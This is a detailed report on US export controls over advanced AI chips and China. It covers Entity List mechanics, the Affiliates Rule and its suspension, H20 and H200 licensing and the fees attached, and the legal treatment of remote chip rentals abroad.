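The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. A listed company may ask for removal, but the restrictions stay in force while the committee considers the request.

Each entry on the Entity List specifies which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. Some entries cover only certain goods, but many cover everything subject to the EAR, and BIS most often reviews applications under a presumption of denial. License exceptions are rarely available. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee or the end user, so a seller can need a license to ship to an unlisted hospital if the freight company handling the shipment is on the list.

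### Footnotes for foreign-made goods

A listing by itself covers only items that are already subject to the EAR. For example, a South Korean company that makes ordinary memory chips on American machines can usually sell them to a listed buyer without a US license, because the chips are well below the AI chip thresholds and contain almost no US parts. BIS can change this by adding a footnote to the buyer's entry. The footnote applies one of the foreign direct product rules to that buyer.

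Huawei's entry carries footnote 1, so the Korean company needs authorization to sell its memory chips to Huawei, or to another manufacturer that it knows will put them in equipment Huawei has ordered. Under footnote 1, license exceptions can apply to these foreign-made goods, and BIS reviews applications case by case if the goods support telecom equipment below the 5G level.

| Footnote | Who has it | Foreign-made goods it covers |
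|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Goods made with specified US technology or equipment |
| 3 | Military users and buyers connected with Russia and Belarus | Goods covered by a separate rule for those users |
| 4 | Chinese companies involved in supercomputers or AI chips | Goods made with specified US technology or equipment |
| 5 | Companies involved in advanced chip production in China | Certain chip-making machines and parts |

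Cleary notes that, for footnote 5, BIS tells companies to presume that any chip was made with at least one qualifying US tool. A foreign-made machine of a listed type can therefore be covered just because it contains one chip.

### Inspur, Sophgo and Zhipu

BIS added Inspur Group, a large Chinese server and cloud computing company, to the Entity List in March 2023. Two years later it added six Inspur subsidiaries, five listed under China and one under Taiwan. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) says the subsidiaries contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items.

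On 16 January 2025, BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, including Sophgo, the chip designer whose TSMC order matched a die in a Huawei processor. Two of the 16 were in Singapore. BIS said in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that the companies supported the development of advanced chips that help China build weapons and surveillance systems, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and might divert goods to Huawei. All 16 carry a footnote 4 designation and face a presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR.

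On the same day, BIS listed ten companies belonging to Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) that it listed them because they advance China's military modernization through AI research. The notice names no weapon, contract or military customer, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, according to The Edge Malaysia.

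Zhipu's entries have the same presumption of denial as Sophgo's but no footnote 4, so the Korean company would need a license to sell its memory chips to Sophgo, but Zhipu's listing would not normally stop it from selling them to Zhipu. The presumption matters more for advanced chips. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to send certain chips to China case by case, but an application to send them to Zhipu must also overcome the presumption in Zhipu's entry.

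### Subsidiaries that BIS has not listed

The Entity List applies to a listed company and its branches, but not to a separately incorporated subsidiary that BIS hasn't listed. Lawyers call this the "legally distinct" standard, and Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* notes that BIS used it for many years. For two years after BIS listed the Inspur group in 2023, for example, the list did not require a license to send ordinary server parts to six of its subsidiaries. Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025) reports that executives from AMD and Nvidia faced questions about their dealings with Inspur after the group was listed.

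A listed company can also set up a new company, which BIS then has to find and list. The new company may buy goods for itself, but it may not act as a front for its listed owner. BIS says acting as a front probably violates General Prohibition Ten and the ban on helping others break the rules. A seller that knows of the connection should check where the goods will end up.

BIS has two other ways to deal with front companies. It can send a seller an "is informed" letter about a particular customer, and since 2024 it has listed some addresses without naming a company. Anyone using a listed address is subject to its license requirement. This works against shell companies registered at one office, though it may stop working if they move.

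BIS has given conflicting accounts of whether a company's listing covers its branches abroad. In September 2025 it said that a Chinese company's listing had not covered its sales office in Malaysia unless BIS listed the office separately or there was information that the goods were for the Chinese company. But in FAQs updated two months later, BIS says that branches are part of the listed company and that a listing applies wherever the company is. A careful seller would treat the Malaysian office as listed.

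### How the Affiliates Rule adds up ownership

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by one or more listed companies. The rule did the same for companies owned by parties on BIS's Military End-User List and by some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

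Under the rule, an exporter adds together the stakes of all the listed owners. BIS gives an example with two listed companies, A and B, and two unlisted ones, C and D:

- A owns 35 percent of C. A needs a license for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.
- B owns 15 percent of C. B needs a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review.
- C owns 50 percent of D.

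A and B together own 50 percent of C, so the rule covers C. A's terms apply because they are stricter, and they would still apply if A had the 15 percent stake and B the 35. D is covered too, because C is now a restricted company and owns half of it. The calculation "resets" at each level, as the data company Kharon puts it, so exporters don't multiply the stakes, which would give A and B only a 25 percent interest in D (50 percent of 50 percent).

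The reset can also leave companies outside the rule. If A owned 34 percent of C, the stakes held by listed owners would total 49 percent and C would not be covered. D would not be covered either, even if C owned all of it, provided D had no other listed owners.

The footnotes in an owner's Entity List entry also apply to companies covered by the 50 percent rule. If Huawei owned 15 percent of a joint venture and another listed company owned 35 percent, sellers would need a license to send the joint venture the foreign-made goods covered by footnote 1. Huawei's small stake would be enough because the two listed owners together hold 50 percent.

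The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) notes that the rule depends on ownership, not control. If a listed firm owns 40 percent of a company and appoints most of its directors, the company is not automatically covered, though BIS treats the connection as a red flag. The rule also doesn't apply to a listed firm's parent, or to companies in the United States.

### The burden of checking owners

Most controls in part 744 depend on what the seller knows, but BIS enforces the Entity List under strict liability. A seller can therefore violate the Affiliates Rule without knowing who owns its customer, although its knowledge affects the penalty. If it knows that a listed company owns part of the customer but doesn't know how much, it must find out, get a license or find an applicable exception before shipping.

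Before the 50 percent rule, exporters could compare a customer's name with a government list. Under the rule they also have to investigate the customer's owners, an obligation that ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls "eye-popping". BIS accepts that the government's screening list would no longer be complete and that private companies' ownership can be hard to trace.

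BIS replies that exporters should already be making these checks, because the Treasury has long applied the same 50 percent test to sanctioned companies. Commercial databases can help with the checks. BIS also says a lower threshold would have been harder to comply with. It expected the rule to produce about 260 more license applications a year.

That figure probably understates the work, since most ownership checks would end without an application. The comparison with Treasury sanctions is also weaker for foreign companies. A distributor in Thailand that resells American servers must follow the EAR, but it may never have had to screen its customers for the Treasury. The extra burden is smaller for advanced AI chips because sellers already have to identify the buyer's ultimate parent, though they would still have to look for minority stakes that add up to 50 percent.

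### The suspension through January 2027

The rule was in force for six weeks. After trade talks with China, the White House said on 3 November 2025 that the United States would suspend it for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the rule's changes, effective 10 November 2025, and set them to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

On 5 November 2026, BIS filed a notice that extended the suspension of the 50 percent rule through 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled an extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China, according to Kharon. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also linked the decision to the truce. On 9 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced that it would likewise suspend its export controls on 16 US entities for two more months.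 Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China had listed them in April 2025 and banned exports of dual-use goods to them.

As of December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary is again outside the Entity List, even if a listed company owns all of it. The Affiliates Rule will take effect again in January 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts again, so a seller with deliveries planned for 2027 has reason to check its customers' owners now. The suspension is easy to miss because BIS has kept the suspended wording in its online text of section 744.16, with only a note at the end that it is not in force.

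The suspension is hard to justify on security grounds. In September 2025, BIS and four other departments concluded that the "legally distinct" standard did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later, BIS restored that standard without saying that the risk had fallen, and said only that it would continue to evaluate the US interests involved. The United States got relief from Chinese export controls as part of the truce. That relief may have justified the suspension, but that is a judgment about trade as well as security.

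### The list compared with the parent-company test

The parent-company test can cover a buyer that the Entity List misses, such as Inspur Taiwan, one of the six subsidiaries listed in 2025. From November 2023, a seller needed a license to send Inspur Taiwan an H100, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Until March 2025, the Entity List did not require a license to send it anything, because BIS had listed its parent but not the subsidiary.

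The Entity List can also cover a company that has no parent in China. The law firm Fredrikson reports that BIS's March 2025 additions were partly meant to stop entities associated with the Test Flying Academy of South Africa from using US items to train Chinese military forces. A flying school based in South Africa and owned by South Africans would be outside the parent-company test, and shipping AI chips to South Africa doesn't in itself require a license. If BIS lists the school, sellers need a license for whatever its entry covers, which may include flight simulators and office computers as well as chips.

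The parent-company test applies to a new subsidiary from its first day, even if BIS doesn't yet know the subsidiary exists, but it covers only advanced computing items. BIS can add a foreign company from any country to the Entity List and restrict almost anything it buys, but BIS must first identify the company and persuade the End-User Review Committee to list it.

### Renting chips while on the list

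Being on the Entity List does not by itself stop a company from renting computing power. BIS says in its FAQs that the list's license requirements apply only to exports, reexports and transfers of items, although it considers any dealing with a listed company a red flag. BIS has long held that remote use is none of these, so Zhipu's listing would not require a Norwegian data center to get a license before renting it remote access to AI chips. The data center would need to check the license requirements again before sending Zhipu hardware or any software or technology subject to the EAR.

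The data center operator may now need a license for a different reason. Morrison Foerster explains that, for large amounts of computing power, the November 2026 control depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. It covers Zhipu because Zhipu is based in Beijing, and it would also cover a competitor there that is not on the Entity List. It would not cover a company on the Entity List whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in South Africa.

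## How license applications for chips bound for China are decided

An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS online and names the buyer, the other parties, the items and the intended use. BIS normally has nine days to start work on the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department doesn't respond in that time, BIS assumes it has no objection.

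If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Officials from each department discuss it there, and the chair, whom Commerce appoints, decides. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the president. The process should take at most 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

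If BIS intends to refuse a license, it tells the applicant why and gives them 20 days to reply. A refused applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department but has little chance in court, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most judicial review.

The review policy sets the departments' starting position on an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. BIS has applied this presumption to high-end AI chips for China since 2022, which effectively barred their export, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Under case-by-case review, the departments have no default answer and weigh the chip, buyer and use in each application. They can refuse an application that meets every published condition, or approve only some of the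 chips.

### The H20 and the 15 percent share

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 3A090 thresholds and sold it in China without a license until April 2025, when the government sent a letter requiring one. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed course three months later and assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales in China of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15 percent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring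 it.

The arrangement can't have raised much money from Nvidia at first. Chinese regulators had summoned the company at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and they discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

The government's legal authority to charge for a license was also doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a charge of only 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo because the charge depended on that value and not on the port services the exporter used.

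The administration could argue that the companies agreed to pay, but that argument is weak if BIS would not have issued the licenses without the payment. It could also argue that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China is not exported from a US state. That may defeat the constitutional objection, but it doesn't affect the statutory ban on fees. A court challenge was unlikely because the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses.

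### The two limits in the January 2026 rule

After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into the EAR on 15 January 2026. For exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, it now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip has to be under both limits:

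| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit, and BIS names it as an example of a qualifying chip, so BIS probably set the limit to fit it. The bandwidth limit covers all of the chip's memory, including any outside the package, so a designer can't meet it by moving some of the memory elsewhere on the board.

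### The conditions

An exporter whose chip is under both limits must also certify that it meets a long list of conditions. If the exporter has not certified this and does not commit to doing so before shipping, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must report how many it has shipped to US customers. The total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed half the total TPP that US customers have received for use in the United States since the product's US launch. If Nvidia had delivered 1 million H200s to American customers for use in the country, for example, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip sold only in China would have a cap of zero, which discourages manufacturers from designing chips just for that market, as Nvidia did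 with the H20.

The exporter also has to show that the sale won't delay any US customer's order for that chip or for the exporter's other advanced chips. Production for China may not take foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for US users. BIS will have trouble checking this second condition because TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and B200 on closely related processes, and few people outside the two companies can tell what TSMC would have made in place of the chips for China.

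Other conditions concern who will use the chips and for what. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for any of the military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes in part 744. Companies on the Entity List can't take part in the sale or use the chips remotely, so an application to supply Zhipu, which is on the list, would not qualify. The customer must describe how it screens its own users, and the exporter gives BIS this description and an account of the site's physical security.

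If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The customer may not give the weights of models trained on the chips to users not named in the application unless BIS agrees. It also may not give prohibited parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Morgan Lewis calls the attention to remote use a significant departure from BIS's earlier policy.

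An independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before it is exported. The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses itself, and it checks the chips' TPP, memory and connection speed against the application. It must have its headquarters in the United States, cannot be controlled by companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

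The testing should reliably stop an exporter from shipping a chip that is faster than declared. The conditions on users protect much less reliably, because they depend on what a company in China does after the chips arrive. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but it can't observe a Chinese data center's customers as easily as a laboratory can measure a chip.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

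The presumption of denial still applies to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Osaka. Morgan Lewis explains the presumption as a way to stop Chinese companies from evading the conditions by ordering through subsidiaries in third countries.

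That explanation seems incomplete, since BIS could have applied the same conditions to subsidiaries. But the volume cap counts only exports to China and Macau, so it would not have covered chips for a subsidiary in Osaka. BIS also kept the presumption for reexports to China and for direct shipments from foreign factories. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it goes to China, so American laboratories can test it and the government can tax it.

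### The 25 percent tariff

On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of chips at about the same performance level. The legal basis was section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to Morgan Lewis, Trump tied the tariff to his earlier plan to allow H200 sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

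The importer pays the tariff when the chips enter the United States, before they go to the laboratory and on to China. The tariff on a chip with a customs value of $20,000 is $5,000. It may not be exactly a quarter of the revenue, because the customs value can differ from what the Chinese buyer pays. Chips for US data centers, research, startups, public bodies and several other domestic uses are exempt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route through the United States as a way for the government to collect the tariff.

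The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15 percent share, because Congress has authorized import duties under section 232 and the Constitution allows them. But a challenger could argue that a duty with exemptions for most domestic uses is really an export tax collected at import. The new route also removes the defense available for the H20, because a chip sent to China from an American laboratory is plainly an export from a US state.

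### Approvals and deliveries

BIS has approved far more chips than Chinese companies are known to have received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made Nvidia's and AMD's applications public on 19 November 2026. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the companies had requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

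Even if all the approved chips were H200s, the slower of the two, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion. That is more than 17 times the basic three-year quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country.

Deliveries started slowly. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House committee that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, though the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

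By then China's own restrictions were holding back sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities licensed imports case by case. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to leave room for domestic chipmakers, but told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. Shipping them there is compatible with the January rule only because BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. License applications for the companies' data centers in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

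Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved. The tariff on them would have been at most about $600 million if their customs value did not exceed the sale price.

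On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She didn't explain why or say whether it would resume them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. The review policy has not changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and BIS still cites the January rule as the basis for its decisions on the H200.

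### The case for and against sales

Supporters of sales say a ban would push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips and software, and that Huawei would use the revenue to improve both. Many developers already write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching takes considerable work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in April 2026, Technopolis News reports.

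Beijing's import restrictions are some evidence for this argument, because China would have little reason to protect its chipmakers from the H200 if the competition didn't hurt them. But the restrictions also make the strategy less likely to work. If China admits only the chips its developers can't do without, the developers get the computing power and Huawei keeps most of its market.

Chip sales to China also bring revenue to American companies and, through the tariff, to the government. The January rule forbids exports that would delay American orders, which is meant to ensure that sales to China add to US sales rather than replace them. Its success depends on the accuracy of companies' supply certifications, which outsiders can't easily check.

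Opponents of H200 sales object mainly to the chip's computing power. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's and somewhat higher than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, reportedly about 12,800. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. His statement is good evidence that the controls hold back at least one leading Chinese developer, though DeepSeek has still built strong models with the chips it could get.

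The evidence on military use is less direct. BIS approved 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total, for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

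But the Pentagon's list doesn't create a license requirement, and its criteria are broader than the EAR's definition of a military end user. Alibaba and Tencent have denied being military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS accepted buyers the Pentagon distrusts, but its approvals aren't evidence of how those buyers will use the chips.

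Accounts also differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts could be true if officials hurried decisions that were already late.

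### Bills that would limit sales

BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review without asking Congress, and it could do the same for the B200. Several bills would limit this discretion.

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December, and it is not among the three chip bills that Congress has attached to this year's defense bill. The supply conditions in the January rule have a similar aim, but they depend on the exporter's own certification, and BIS can change them.

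One of those three is the AI OVERWATCH Act. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version in April 2026 with bipartisan support. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that the bill would require a license to send advanced AI chips to China, Iran, Russia and other "countries of concern", and would forbid blanket approvals. An earlier House version would have let Congress review and block individual chip licenses, as it can with arms sales.

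The version in the defense bill would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). This would temporarily make BIS's current policy on the B200 law. It would do much less about the H200, which is a generation older and accounts for most of the current dispute.

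Banks told a defense forum in December that more than 60 percent of Americans oppose sending the best chips to China. The survey he cited found 57 percent in favor of strictly limiting such sales and 36 percent against. The survey's 64 percent figure came from a broader question about whether chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage.

The other two measures are the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which deals with chip-making equipment. Beijing has denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the House text of the defense bill, dated 8 December 2026, includes all three. The bill had not become law at the time of that report, but Congress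 was on track to pass it within days.

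## Why renting chips remotely was not treated as an export

A company that couldn't get a license to buy an AI chip could usually rent the same chip in a data center abroad, because BIS treated remote computing as a service, not an export. BIS adopted this view in 2009, long before companies rented thousands of chips to train AI models, and developed it in three advisory opinions. An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS answers one company's question about its own facts, but many other companies have relied on these three, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). BIS still has them on its website.

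### The 2009 opinion on computing capacity

In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, which pools computers in different locations. Its customers sent data and ran programs on the company's computers over the internet. They first had to download some software, most of it open source, and the company could not see which applications they were running.

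In its reply of 13 January 2009, BIS said that the EAR do not cover the supply of computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider doesn't have to ask about a customer's nationality.

The company also asked who was responsible when a customer took the results of a calculation out of the country. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to control a shipment as a "principal party in interest", meaning a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that customers get the main benefit from exporting their own results, so the provider isn't the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But when a foreign customer downloads its results from an American server, the customer can't be the exporter either, because an exporter has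 to be in the United States.

BIS had already restricted remote use in one setting. License Exception APP let companies export certain computers only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS said in 2009 that this condition did not apply to a cloud service if a customer's work could run on many machines at once and nobody could tell which ones. That exemption fits today's AI rentals poorly, because a developer training a large model often reserves a particular cluster for months or years, and the operator knows which racks the developer is using.

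### The 2011 and 2014 opinions

The January 2011 opinion was about a cloud provider's own staff. The EAR treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A customer might store controlled designs on a server where a foreign network administrator could read them. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS replied that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it did not need deemed export licenses for such staff.

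In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the lawyer Clif Burns objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. He also noted that BIS had not addressed whether the customer was liable for putting the designs there.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the agency's 2009 reasoning to software. A company planning a service whose customers would use applications on a server instead of downloading them asked whether certain foreign governments would need a license to use restricted encryption software this way. BIS said they would not, because the customer only sends data to the server and gets processed data back, but added that there might still be an export of technology. The answer also matters for chip rental, because a developer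 that rents a server uses the software installed on it.

Latham & Watkins notes that BIS never meant the three opinions to be a complete set of rules for the cloud. In 2016 BIS amended the EAR so that, under certain conditions, storing or sending properly encrypted technology is not an export, but it did not change its position on computing capacity.

### The argument in steps

Applied to AI chips, the reasoning runs as follows:

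1. The Export Control Reform Act authorizes the government to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, which are goods, software and technology.
2. A rented chip stays in the provider's data center.
3. The customer uses software on the server but doesn't download it.
4. The provider doesn't release any controlled technology to the customer, such as unpublished manuals.
5. The provider has therefore exported nothing to the customer, and needs no license to serve it even if shipping it the same chip would require one.

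Burns's objection in 2011 was about the release of technology. He was more sympathetic to BIS's view of hosted software, but he still called the agency's approach to downloads "literalist" in Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*.

For AI chips, the weakest point is the inference that if a chip has not moved, nothing the EAR cover has happened. The EAR also regulate a change of end user within a foreign country. If a Chinese company has exclusive use of a cluster in Malaysia for five years, a critic can argue that it has become the end user, even though the racks haven't moved and still belong to someone else. The 2009 opinion did not consider this argument. BIS adopted something close to it in November 2026, when it began to treat some changes in a data center's customers as transfers.

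Most critics in Congress accepted that the law did not cover rental, and tried to change the law.

### What still needed a license

According to the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider does export if it sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, or unpublished instructions or consulting advice on how to use the system. Published software doesn't count. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that providers could export in this way without realizing it.

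BIS also made an exception for weapons work, under the section 744.6 rule on US persons. In 2009, a US provider needed a license if it knew its service would directly assist missile work in a D:4 country or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. The rule now covers military intelligence too, and BIS applied it to model training in its May 2025 statement.

Treasury sanctions are separate from the EAR and cover services. Burns gave the example of an American cloud provider with a customer in Iran. In BIS's view, the provider might not be exporting any software, but it would still be violating the sanctions.

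Finally, the operator had to obtain its chips lawfully and keep any promise it had made to BIS about who could use them.

### Rentals in Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan

The best-documented rentals became public through newspaper investigations, mainly by *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. The Chinese company Inspur, which is on the Entity List, owns a third of Aivres's parent.

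ByteDance's arrangement in Malaysia is much larger. It has leased servers with H100 chips there from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. In March 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the two companies were planning to add about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

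The planned Malaysian cluster would have a total TPP of about 1.3 billion, at about 36,000 per chip, which is equivalent to about 82,000 H100s. That is roughly eight times the computing power of the approximately 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received in China under US licenses by mid-August 2026.

Tencent reportedly rents through Datasection, a Japanese company with Blackwell chips mainly in Japan and Australia. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*, said that one large customer, which it identified as Tencent, had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of 15,000 chips. Datasection hasn't named the customer. Almost all of its AI infrastructure revenue comes through NauNau Japan, an intermediary in Tokyo, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*,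 so Datasection's published accounts don't show who uses the chips.

Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models in Southeast Asian data centers by November 2025. Accounts differ on which chips they used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) mentions the H20, while TechSpot says such clusters typically use faster chips from the H100 and A100 families. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that many Chinese customers in the region have signed five- to seven-year contracts.

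All three larger arrangements appear to have been lawful when the companies made them. Carnegie describes such rentals as neither secret nor illegal at the time, and lawyers told *The Wall Street Journal* that INF Tech's arrangement was legal. In practice, none of the host countries then needed a license for the chips, and the reported operators were not Chinese-owned.

The harder legal question is whether the seller supplied the chips "for" the Chinese tenant, which would have triggered the parent-company requirement. If the tenant pays for the servers or controls them, the operator may be an owner in name only. Aolani says that its customers neither own its chips nor have any claim over them. But it had only about $100 million of hardware before the planned expansion. It isn't clear who would fund the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU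 cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Renting out chips is also no defense for an operator if the chips end up in China. US officials have investigated whether this happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

### How much Chinese companies rent

No public record shows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers have estimated it in "H100-equivalents", which compare each chip's peak 8-bit speed with an H100's.

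ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives a median estimate of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents rented by Chinese companies, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew values from a range assigned to each known project, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. Rented chips made up more than a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use, a larger share than chips made in China, chips bought legally or chips smuggled in. The largest source of uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

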